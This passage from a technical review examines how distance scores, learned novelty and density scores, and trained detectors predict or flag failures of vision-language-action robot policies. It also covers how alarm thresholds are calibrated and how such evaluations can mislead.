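The new AUROC figures could have the same problem as those from the first experiment, with types of change in place of tasks. A blank wrist image reduced success to zero, so much of a score's AUROC can come from recognising blank images, just as it could earlier come from recognising undemonstrated tasks. The score need not distinguish between two starts that both have a blank image or both have dim light. Keller and colleagues do not report the AUROC within a single type of change. It should be checked because the type of change alone predicted failure better than guessing in the VLA-Scope results for OpenVLA.

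### Handing uncertain cases to a stronger policy

A score can be used to decide when the robot should pass a job to a more capable helper, such as a person or a stronger policy. This decision depends partly on how much better the helper would do, as an example with four starting situations shows.

| Start | Usual policy succeeds | Stronger policy succeeds | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
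| A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 50% | −10 |

The usual policy averages 45%. If the stronger policy can take only one start, giving it B raises the average to 60%. Giving it C, the start that a perfect predictor of failure would rank as most likely to fail, leaves the average at 45%, because both policies fail there.

In symbols, let $p_i$ and $s_i$ be the success rates of the usual and the stronger policy from start $i$, and let $R_q$ be the fraction $q$ of starts with the highest scores. The combined success rate is

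$$A(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_i+\mathbb{1}[i\in R_q]\,(s_i-p_i)\Big]$$

Keller and colleagues computed this for every fraction of starts handed over, from none to all. They averaged the gain over a random order and divided it by the average gain of the best order in hindsight, so a random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1.

In the first experiment, the stronger policy had trained on demonstrations of all 40 tasks and succeeded in about 80% of rollouts. With all tasks pooled, the decoder head scored 0.51, the context head 0.50, disagreement 0.48 and the demonstration count 0.52. Within tasks, the decoder head scored highest after ten rounds, at 0.11. For comparison, the researchers ran each policy once from every start and ranked the starts by the observed gain. This ranking scored 0.27 on the other rollouts, more than twice the decoder head's within-task score.

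With deliberate changes, the order reversed. Within tasks, the decoder head reached 0.46 and the other two scores reached 0.40, while ranking by one earlier run of each policy reached only 0.21. A single pass or fail gives little information when outcomes are noisy, whereas a change such as a blank camera can be detected before the robot moves.

The stronger policy in this experiment had the same architecture as the usual policy and trained on the same demonstrations, plus altered versions of them. Both policies succeeded on 79% of clean starts. The stronger policy's advantage was largest for a blank wrist camera (50% against 0%), strongly reworded instructions (58% against 13%) and synonyms for the objects (68% against 27%). A moved camera hurt both policies about equally, and when something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 points worse. The experiment favoured handing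 over to the stronger policy, because that policy had trained on the same changes used in the test. Handing over to a policy without that training might gain much less from the same ranking.

### Requesting new demonstrations

The scores can also guide data collection. At the start of each round, SAVE, the method Römer and colleagues propose, averages the scores within each task. It then draws tasks at random, with probability proportional to the average score raised to a power, and requests a demonstration from the most uncertain start in each drawn task. With a power of 2.5, which worked best for SmolVLA, a task with twice the average score of another is 5.7 times as likely to be drawn.

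Keller and colleagues also used their own scores instead of disagreement to choose which demonstrations to request. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of rollouts with the context head, 61.9% with disagreement, 61.8% with the decoder head and 54.7% with random requests. Three training seeds are too few to rank the guided methods. Some random requests returned demonstrations that the policy already had, so they added only about 46 new ones, while both distance scores added 75. Some of the gain over random requests may therefore come from having more data.

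Most of the benefit again seems to come from distinguishing between tasks rather than between starting situations within a task. On SmolVLA, Römer and colleagues found that sampling tasks by uncertainty instead of evenly raised the success rate by 11.1 percentage points. Choosing the most uncertain start within the sampled task, instead of a random one, added 3.4 points. In their trials on a real arm, 150 requests guided by disagreement led to an average success rate of 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method.

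### Checking a score on one's own policy

A team can find out fairly quickly which of these abilities a distance score has. Keller and colleagues recommend comparing the score with a demonstration-count baseline, reporting results separately within each task, repeating rollouts from each start, and testing changes known to matter.

The team should try the count first because it takes almost no effort. If $1/(1+n)$ ranks the tasks as well as the distance does, the result across tasks shows only that the score separates well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. The team should then compute the AUROC separately for each task that has both successes and failures and average the results, because an AUROC pooled over all tasks can be high for the reason given in the bowls-and-mugs example.

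Repeats show how much of the outcome is luck, but a few of them reveal very little about any single start. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate from few trials. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

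The formula gives these intervals for the true success rate from one start:

| Rollouts from the start | None succeed | A third or half succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–56% | 6–79% (1 of 3) | 44–100% |
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% (5 of 10) | 72–100% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 40–60% (50 of 100) | 96–100% |

A policy can fail three out of three rollouts from a start where it usually succeeds. Comparing two starts takes far more rollouts. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials for each. Comparing one pair of starts would then take about four hours at 20 seconds per simulated rollout, so a team has to judge a score over many starts at once.

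How to divide a fixed number of rollouts depends on what the team wants to know. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives a formula for the variance of an average success rate measured with $J$ repeats from each of $K$ starts:

$$\frac{\sigma^2+B/J}{K}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across starts, and $B$ is the average variance between repeats. The figures from Keller and colleagues after ten rounds give a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.056 within a task and a $B$ of about 0.11. For the same number of rollouts, using new starts gives a more precise estimate of the average than repeating old ones. With 150 rollouts for a task, one from each of 150 starts gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, whereas ten from each of 15 starts gives 6.7.

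However, single rollouts cannot separate a hard start from bad luck. *RoboSeed* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its test of a VLA on 10,030 altered LIBERO scenes, each run once. With the same values of $\sigma^2$ and $B$, lasting differences would account for only 34% of the variance among starts in a task after one rollout each, 60% after three, and 84% after ten. Two or three repeats from as many starts as the budget allows are a reasonable compromise, since they are enough to estimate the noise and the upper limit it puts on the AUROC.

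Confidence intervals should group rollouts from the same start, because three rollouts from one scene are not independent. Keller and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole starts and recomputing the result for each set. Even with 4,500 rollouts, their interval for the decoder head was 0.10 wide, so a test with a tenth as many rollouts could easily fail to detect a similarly good score.

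The repeats must also begin from the same scene, which the software does not always ensure. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) reports a test of LIBERO in LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library, with four simulated scenes running at a time. When some rollouts ended earlier than others, the next four used starting states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two policies that finish at different speeds can therefore face different scenes under the same episode number. Islam used simple stand-in controllers and did not estimate how many published results this affects. Recording which starting state each rollout uses is an easy precaution, and Keller and colleagues went further by checking that the opening observations were identical.

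Finally, the team should add visible changes to the scene and measure how each one affects the success rate. They should include harmless changes, such as slightly dimmer light, as well as damaging ones, because a score that flags both equally will waste tests and requests for help. They should measure small effects a second time before relying on them. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), one measure of how combined changes affect π0.5 was −7 points, with a 95% interval that just excluded zero, but an independent repeat of the evaluation gave −3. Most of the larger effects in that study replicated. The team can then compute the AUROC within each type of change as well as within each task, which would show whether the score can rank two starts that have the same dim light.

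## Raising alarms while the robot is working

A runtime monitor computes a new score each time the policy plans an action chunk, often several times a second. It can therefore respond to events after the opening scene, such as the gripper knocking over the mug.

Each new score can trigger a false alarm, so the designer has to decide how to combine scores over time. The designer also has to decide whether to compare each observation with the demonstrations or with the policy's earlier rollouts.

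### From step scores to an alarm

The simplest rule raises the alarm at the first score above the threshold. It is fast, but a single odd camera frame can trigger it. A moving average is steadier. Seligmann and colleagues smooth one of their scores by adding 90% of the previous average to 10% of the new value. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average is 0.1 after one update and 0.65 after ten, so brief glitches have little effect but true alarms come later. Other methods add up the scores in a sliding window, or all the scores since the rollout began. A running total grows even when nothing is wrong, so it needs a threshold that rises with time.

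A time-varying threshold follows the scores that successful rollouts usually have at each stage. If $\mu_t$ is their average score at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ measures their spread, the threshold is

$$\zeta_t=\mu_t+h\,\sigma_t$$

To choose $h$, the tester takes a separate group of successful rollouts and finds the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ in each, where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$. The tester then applies the usual conformal rule to these maximum values to get $h$. Because each rollout contributes one number, the false-alarm limit applies to the whole rollout and not to each step.

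Suppose the scores of successful rollouts average 2 while the arm approaches the mug and 5 while the gripper closes, with a spread of 1 throughout, and $h$ is 3. The threshold is then 5 during the approach and 8 during the grasp. A constant threshold would have to be about 8 to avoid false alarms during normal grasps, so it would miss a score of 6 during the approach.

The benefit varies between policies. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, replacing a constant conformal threshold with a time-varying one raised a detector's balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.89 for π0 but made almost no difference for OpenVLA. Time-varying thresholds are also poorly suited to tasks whose successful rollouts differ greatly in length, because step 50 may fall during the approach in one rollout and the grasp in another. Seligmann and colleagues used constant thresholds for this reason.

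Rollout length can also make a useless score look informative. A successful rollout ends when the task is done, whereas a failing one often continues until time runs out. Suppose successes last 100 steps, failures last 300, and the score is pure noise. If the threshold is set so that 20% of successes trigger the alarm, then $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of failures will trigger it, because they last three times as long. The balanced accuracy is then 64%, compared with 50% for chance. Evaluators can guard against this by including a baseline that uses only elapsed time, or by counting only alarms that come before the robot's mistake.

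### Three kinds of stored data

Researchers often describe a runtime score simply as detecting unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", inputs. What the score measures depends on the stored data.

A distance to the training demonstrations measures how far the robot has strayed from what people showed it. Only this kind of distance directly tests the hypothesis that policies fail far from their training data.

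Distance to the policy's successful rollouts differs slightly from distance to the demonstrations, because the rollouts contain information about what this policy can do. Suppose a policy often misses the mug's handle, backs off and succeeds at the second attempt. If no demonstrator ever did this, the retry lies far from the demonstrations but close to the successful rollouts. A situation that appears in the demonstrations may also lie far from the successful rollouts if the policy has never handled it successfully.

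Some studies also store failed rollouts and subtract one distance from the other:

$$s(z)=d(z,\text{successes})-d(z,\text{failures})$$

The score is high when the current embedding $z$ lies closer to earlier failures than to earlier successes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both use this score for their distance baselines. With it, the distance methods use the same labelled failures as the trained detectors they are compared with.

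However, the subtraction removes much of the information about novelty. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the embedding might lie 5 units from both groups. The score would then be 0, a neutral value, even though nothing in the stored data resembles the scene. Results for this kind of score are therefore weak evidence for or against the original hypothesis.

### Distance to the demonstrations

VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues' method, measures distance from the training data using the vectors that the policy's last layer turns into actions. Each action in the chunk has one vector of 1,024 numbers. Before deployment, the researchers run the policy once on its fine-tuning data and record the mean and covariance of the vectors at each position in the chunk. During a rollout, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance at every position and keep the largest.

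VLA-FAIL also checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk before the policy plans again, so the rest of the old plan overlaps with the new one. The consistency score is the average difference between the gripper positions in the overlapping parts, divided by the range of the planned movement. A 1 cm difference counts as 0.5 during a 2 cm adjustment but 0.05 during a 20 cm reach. Successful robots also change their plans occasionally, so the researchers smooth this score with the moving average described earlier. The alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold.

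STAC, an earlier method, also compares overlapping plans, but it samples many at each step and compares their distributions. Seligmann and colleagues found this too slow to run in real time with large policies. VLA-FAIL needs only one plan and adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to a policy call of 77 to 136 milliseconds.

They tested the scores on π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, using six real-robot tasks with about 80 rollouts each and altered LIBERO tasks in simulation. The first number in each cell below is the average precision, which is the share of alarms that are true, averaged over all possible thresholds. A perfect score gives 1, and guessing gives the share of rollouts that fail. The number in brackets combines precision with the delay before the alarm, and lower is better.

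| Tests and policy | Training distance alone | Action consistency alone | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, X-VLA | 0.91 (0.20) | 0.95 (0.22) | 0.94 (0.19) |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 0.72 (0.33) | 0.83 (0.31) | 0.77 (0.31) |
| Simulation, X-VLA | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.96 (0.27) | 0.94 (0.18) |
| Simulation, π0.5 | 0.64 (0.52) | 0.75 (0.46) | 0.72 (0.47) |

Distance was less precise than action consistency in every row, and adding it to consistency slightly lowered the average precision. Its main benefit was speed, and only for X-VLA. Seligmann and colleagues favour the combination because it is dependable across tasks. On a long task with a drawer, for example, distance was more precise than consistency for both policies. They also found that consistency works well when a failing robot moves jerkily, while distance tends to do better when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt or falls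 back on a default movement.

Some of the high values are less impressive because the policy failed so often. On a stacking task, X-VLA failed roughly 70% of its rollouts, so guessing would have scored about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for distance.

An alarm also needs a threshold, and the distance score performed erratically once one was set. On the real robot, Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds from 20 successful rollouts with a false-alarm limit of 5%. With only 20 rollouts, the conformal threshold is the largest of their scores, so one unusual rollout can make it too high for failures to reach. On the kitchen task, distance alone detected all of X-VLA's failures but only 1% of π0.5's. On a task with blocks, it detected 7% of X-VLA's failures and 3% of π0.5's.

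The choice of noise sample was a problem as well as the threshold. For π0.5 in the kitchen, distance had an average precision of 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82 over three repeats that differed only in the noise sample fed to the policy. A team using this method should try several noise samples before settling on one.

In simulation, with the same false-alarm limit, distance detected all of X-VLA's failures and 20% to 44% of π0.5's, depending on the group of tasks. Perfect detection is hard to reconcile with X-VLA's average precision of 0.87, so the gap between the policies may be smaller than it appears. But distance worked better for X-VLA on both measures, which suggests that a distance score validated on one policy needs to be validated again on another.

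### Learned scores for novelty and density

A monitor can use a small trained network, rather than a distance formula, to recognise familiar embeddings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FIPER. One network has random weights that never change, and a second is trained to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Because the second network is trained only on those observations, the difference between the two outputs tends to be large on unfamiliar ones. Both networks take the policy's embedding of the observation as input, and FIPER adds up the differences over a sliding window.

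FIPER combines this novelty score with action entropy, which measures how widely the policy's plans are scattered. At each planning step, the policy generates a batch of action chunks from the same observation. For each future action, FIPER sorts the samples into bins and computes the entropy. If five of ten samples fall in a bin for the handle and five in a bin for the rim, the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If all ten fall in different bins, it is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The variance could be the same in both cases, but only the scattered samples suggest that the policy has no clear plan.

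FIPER raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds, which vary over time. Römer and colleagues report that it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead estimates how densely successful examples cover each region of the embedding space. It trains a flow-matching model to turn random noise into embeddings from successful executions. While the robot is working, it runs the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the current embedding. An unusual embedding should lead back to an unusually long noise vector, so the vector's length serves as the score. Xu and colleagues compared scores based on novelty, smoothness and action consistency, and this density score did best.

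Seligmann and colleagues tested whether such learned scores improve on a plain formula. They applied all three to the same last-layer vectors from the training data, so this comparison isolates the distance part of each method. On the real robot, these were the average precisions:

| Score on the same training features | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Random-network novelty, as in FIPER | 0.92 | 0.73 |
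| Learned density, as in FAIL-Detect | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The differences are small, and the learned scores took more than twice as long to prepare. The choice of features had a much larger effect. When the researchers used vectors computed from fresh noise at every step of action generation, the precision of the novelty score for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. For these two policies, at least, a team would gain more from stable features than from a more elaborate formula.

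The action-entropy part of FIPER had an average precision of 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.67 for π0.5 on the same real tasks, so neither part was clearly better on its own.

### Familiar failures and harmless novelty

Distance misses a failure when the policy's inputs and internal features look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a policy that confidently stops too early or ignores an instruction. Its features stay close to the training data and its successive plans are consistent, so neither VLA-FAIL score rises.

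Such failures can be common. When Podolinsky and colleagues ran the VLA GR00T-N1.7 on simulated LIBERO-X tasks, 37% of failures involved acting on the wrong object and 12% involved the wrong destination. A robot that neatly picks up a bowl when told to pick up a mug produces images much like those in the bowl demonstrations. On their real arm, 57% of failures were failed grasps, which the cameras may not show until the object has slipped.

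A vision-language model monitoring the robot's video might detect a wrong object, but it is slow. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, one such monitor took 2.3 seconds per judgement and had a balanced accuracy of 0.71. A small detector trained on the policy's embeddings took 0.001 seconds and reached 0.84.

FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans disagree. This helps avoid the opposite error, an alarm over harmless novelty such as new wallpaper, because the plans may still agree. But it also suppresses the alarm when the plans agree on the wrong movement in an unfamiliar scene, such as descending on a fallen mug as if it were upright.

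A calculation shows how large this trade-off can be. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that fail, $D$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and $F$ the share of successes that do. The share of alarms that are true is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

If a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, a monitor that flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes will raise 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its alarms will be true. Now suppose we add a second signal that has the same error rates and errs independently of the first.

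| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both signals must fire | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Either signal may fire | 96 | 171 | 36% |

Requiring both signals removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses 36 failures instead of 20. Accepting either signal misses only 4 failures but nearly doubles the false alarms. Real signals tend to be wrong in the same cases, so the rules differ less in practice.

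In π0.5's real drawer task, distance alone caught 61% of failures and raised false alarms in 12% of successes. VLA-FAIL as a whole, which accepts either signal, caught 69% of failures but raised false alarms in 33% of successes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a needless stop is compared with a missed failure. Many needless stops might be justified for a robot handling glassware near people, but probably not for one sorting soft toys.

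The rule for combining two signals also affects the guaranteed limit on false alarms. If each signal has a limit of 5%, an alarm that requires both will stay within 5%, because it can't sound more often than either signal alone. An alarm that accepts either could reach 10%, so the designer should give each signal a limit of 2.5% to keep the total within 5%.

### Distance against detectors trained on failures

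A team that has recorded failures can train a detector on them. SAFE, introduced in 2025, trains a small network on the policy's embeddings and labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure. This mislabels much of the data, because a robot may work correctly for 20 seconds before it drops a mug.

Hide-and-Seek also needs only the final outcome of each rollout, but uses it differently. Its detector processes the embeddings in sequence. During training, the highest score in a failed rollout must exceed the highest score in a successful one by some margin. Another training term locates the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's scores and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

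*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares these detectors with distance scores on ten tasks at a time. Three of the ten were new to the monitor, which had no rollouts of them for training or for setting its threshold. The table gives balanced accuracy in simulation, first for familiar tasks and then for new ones, averaged over three ways of choosing the new tasks and over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. OpenVLA and π0 ran on tasks from LIBERO-10, and π0.5 ran on tasks from VLABench.

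| Score | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, nearest neighbours | 0.758 / 0.639 | 0.580 / 0.623 | 0.535 / 0.704 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.637 / 0.611 |
| Learned density | 0.658 / 0.545 | 0.786 / 0.681 | 0.618 / 0.674 |
| Random-network novelty | 0.526 / 0.509 | 0.706 / 0.520 | 0.628 / 0.551 |
| STAC | 0.665 / 0.624 | 0.619 / 0.490 | 0.615 / 0.591 |
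| SAFE (sums step scores) | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.788 / 0.641 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.852 / 0.834 | 0.885 / 0.892 | 0.856 / 0.713 |

The methods in the first four rows subtract the score for failures from the score for successes. Even with the failure data, they did much worse than the trained detectors on familiar tasks. No distance formula was best for every policy. Cosine distance beat Mahalanobis distance by 9 points for OpenVLA but was 21 points worse for π0. Many of the distance results are also close to the 64% that pure noise achieved in the earlier example. Because there was no baseline that used only elapsed time, it is unclear how much of that accuracy reflects the longer duration of failures.

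The study also includes a real xArm 6 controlled by π0.5, with four tasks involving cubes and four involving kitchen objects. On the tasks new to the monitor, the balanced accuracies were:

| Score | Cubes | Kitchen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, nearest neighbours | 0.658 | 0.644 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 0.630 |
| Learned density | 0.660 | 0.837 |
| SAFE (sums step scores) | 0.797 | 0.878 |
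| Hide-and-Seek | 0.914 | 0.972 |

Each test of a new task had only 40 rollouts, so a single figure could easily be off by 5 points or more. The gap between Hide-and-Seek and the two simple distances is much larger than that.

### Alarms that come before the mistake

Balanced accuracy counts an alarm as correct if it sounds at any point during a failed rollout, even if the robot has already failed. Measuring an alarm's timing requires a label for when each failure began. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2 to label these times from video. Four human raters checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 91% of them.

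For the failures it caught, Hide-and-Seek raised the alarm before the mark by an average of 2% to 8% of the rollout's length. The version of SAFE that adds up its scores was late in three of four settings. On new tasks with OpenVLA, its alarms came more than a quarter of the rollout after the mistake, probably because a running total takes time to build up. Even with an average lead of 2%, many individual alarms could still have come too late.

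Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of all failures in which the first alarm came no later than the mistake. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses the average image and instruction tokens from the middle of the policy. They trained it only on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure and not its aftermath. When they labelled failed rollouts in other ways on LIBERO-X, early detection fell by an average of 24% to 50%.

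The next table shows the percentage of failures caught in time in simulation, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random as soon as they start would score 20%. As before, familiar tasks come first and tasks new to the monitor second. Both distances are again the distance to successes minus the distance to failures.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SAFE (reads steps in sequence) | VLA-TuG |
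|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 86 / 40 | 73 / 24 | 76 / 35 | 75 / 48 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71 / 29 | 56 / 23 | 74 / 51 | 71 / 47 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 70 / 31 | 71 / 29 | 65 / 40 | 68 / 40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64 / 22 | 65 / 20 | 65 / 41 | 67 / 47 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71 / 16 | 69 / 19 | 63 / 30 | 68 / 39 |

On familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance was about as good as the trained detectors, and it had the highest score in two of the five tests. It did much worse on new tasks. When the monitor had no rollouts of a whole skill, such as pushing buttons, the score for Mahalanobis distance fell from 71% to 16%, below random flagging. The trained detectors also got worse, but less so.

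Scores based on actions performed poorly on both familiar and new tasks. STAC caught 21% to 34% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 18% to 36% on new ones. ActProbe, a small network whose inputs are the instruction and two signals from the planned actions, caught 12% to 39% on familiar tasks and 14% to 30% on new ones.

On a real Kinova arm with eight tasks, every method did worse. On familiar tasks, the two distances scored 43% and 45%, SAFE 45% and VLA-TuG 48%. On new tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored 20%, nearest neighbours 8%, SAFE 25% and VLA-TuG 26%. The results varied too much between data splits to rank the two trained detectors, and moving the marked failure times one second later put SAFE ahead.

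The collapse on new tasks may not apply to distance from the demonstrations. The tasks were new to the monitor, but the policy on the Kinova arm had trained on demonstrations of all eight. A reference set of those demonstrations would have covered the held-out task, whereas the rollouts from the other seven did not. Neither study tested such a reference set, and VLA-FAIL's evaluation did not hold out tasks in this way. A direct comparison of demonstrations and rollouts as reference data, with the same policy and failures, would be valuable.

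At this scale, storing every step of every rollout also meant that the nearest-neighbour search needed 3 gigabytes and took 13 milliseconds per step, compared with 54 milliseconds for the policy itself. Mahalanobis distance took 0.4 milliseconds and VLA-TuG took 0.1.

### False-alarm limits on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how far the false alarm rate exceeds the conformal limit on new tasks, where the limit is no longer guaranteed. They used VLA-TuG's scores in 14 LIBERO-X runs with different held-out tasks or calibration data. With a constant threshold and a limit of 20%, false alarms occurred in 19% of successful rollouts on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. With a limit of 30%, the figures were 29% and 57%.

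The limit held in 57% of individual runs on familiar tasks and 21% on new ones. The guarantee covers the average over many draws of calibration data, so individual runs should fall on both sides of the limit. The 57% is therefore not a sign of failure, although Podolinsky and colleagues present it as a weakness. On new tasks, however, the average was nearly double the limit.

Podolinsky and colleagues limit both false alarms and missed failures with a calibration procedure called Learn-then-Test. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. For each candidate threshold, the program counts the false alarms and the missed or late failures in the calibration data. It accepts the threshold only if each count is so low that it would be very unlikely if the true rate were worse than the user's target. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets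 both targets on similar data. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, so the user knows that the monitor cannot support those targets.

With a false-alarm limit of 20% and an early-detection target of 35%, the procedure found a threshold in 7 of the 14 runs. All seven thresholds met both requirements on familiar tasks. On new tasks, five met the false-alarm limit and four met the detection target.

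The ordinary threshold did much worse, meeting the 20% limit on new tasks in only 3 of 14 runs. But the comparison leaves out the seven runs in which joint calibration gave no threshold, and joint calibration also sets much more cautious thresholds. An ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% limit performed almost identically on new tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 16% and 35% of failures caught in time, compared with 16% and 37% for joint calibration. The main advantages of joint calibration are thus that it states a minimum for detection and gives no threshold when the data cannot support one.

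With the formula used earlier, the two targets also give a minimum share of true alarms. About 58% of rollouts failed in these experiments, so a detection rate of at least 35% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20% guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are true. For a policy that fails in only 10% of rollouts, the same targets would guarantee at least 16%.

Joint calibration requires recorded failures, and good policies rarely fail. Each calibration set in the LIBERO-X runs contained 92 to 120 failures. A policy that fails 10% of the time would need about 1,000 rollouts to produce 100 failures, which is manageable in simulation but a lot on a real arm. Podolinsky and colleagues had too little calibration data from their own arm to use joint calibration on it.
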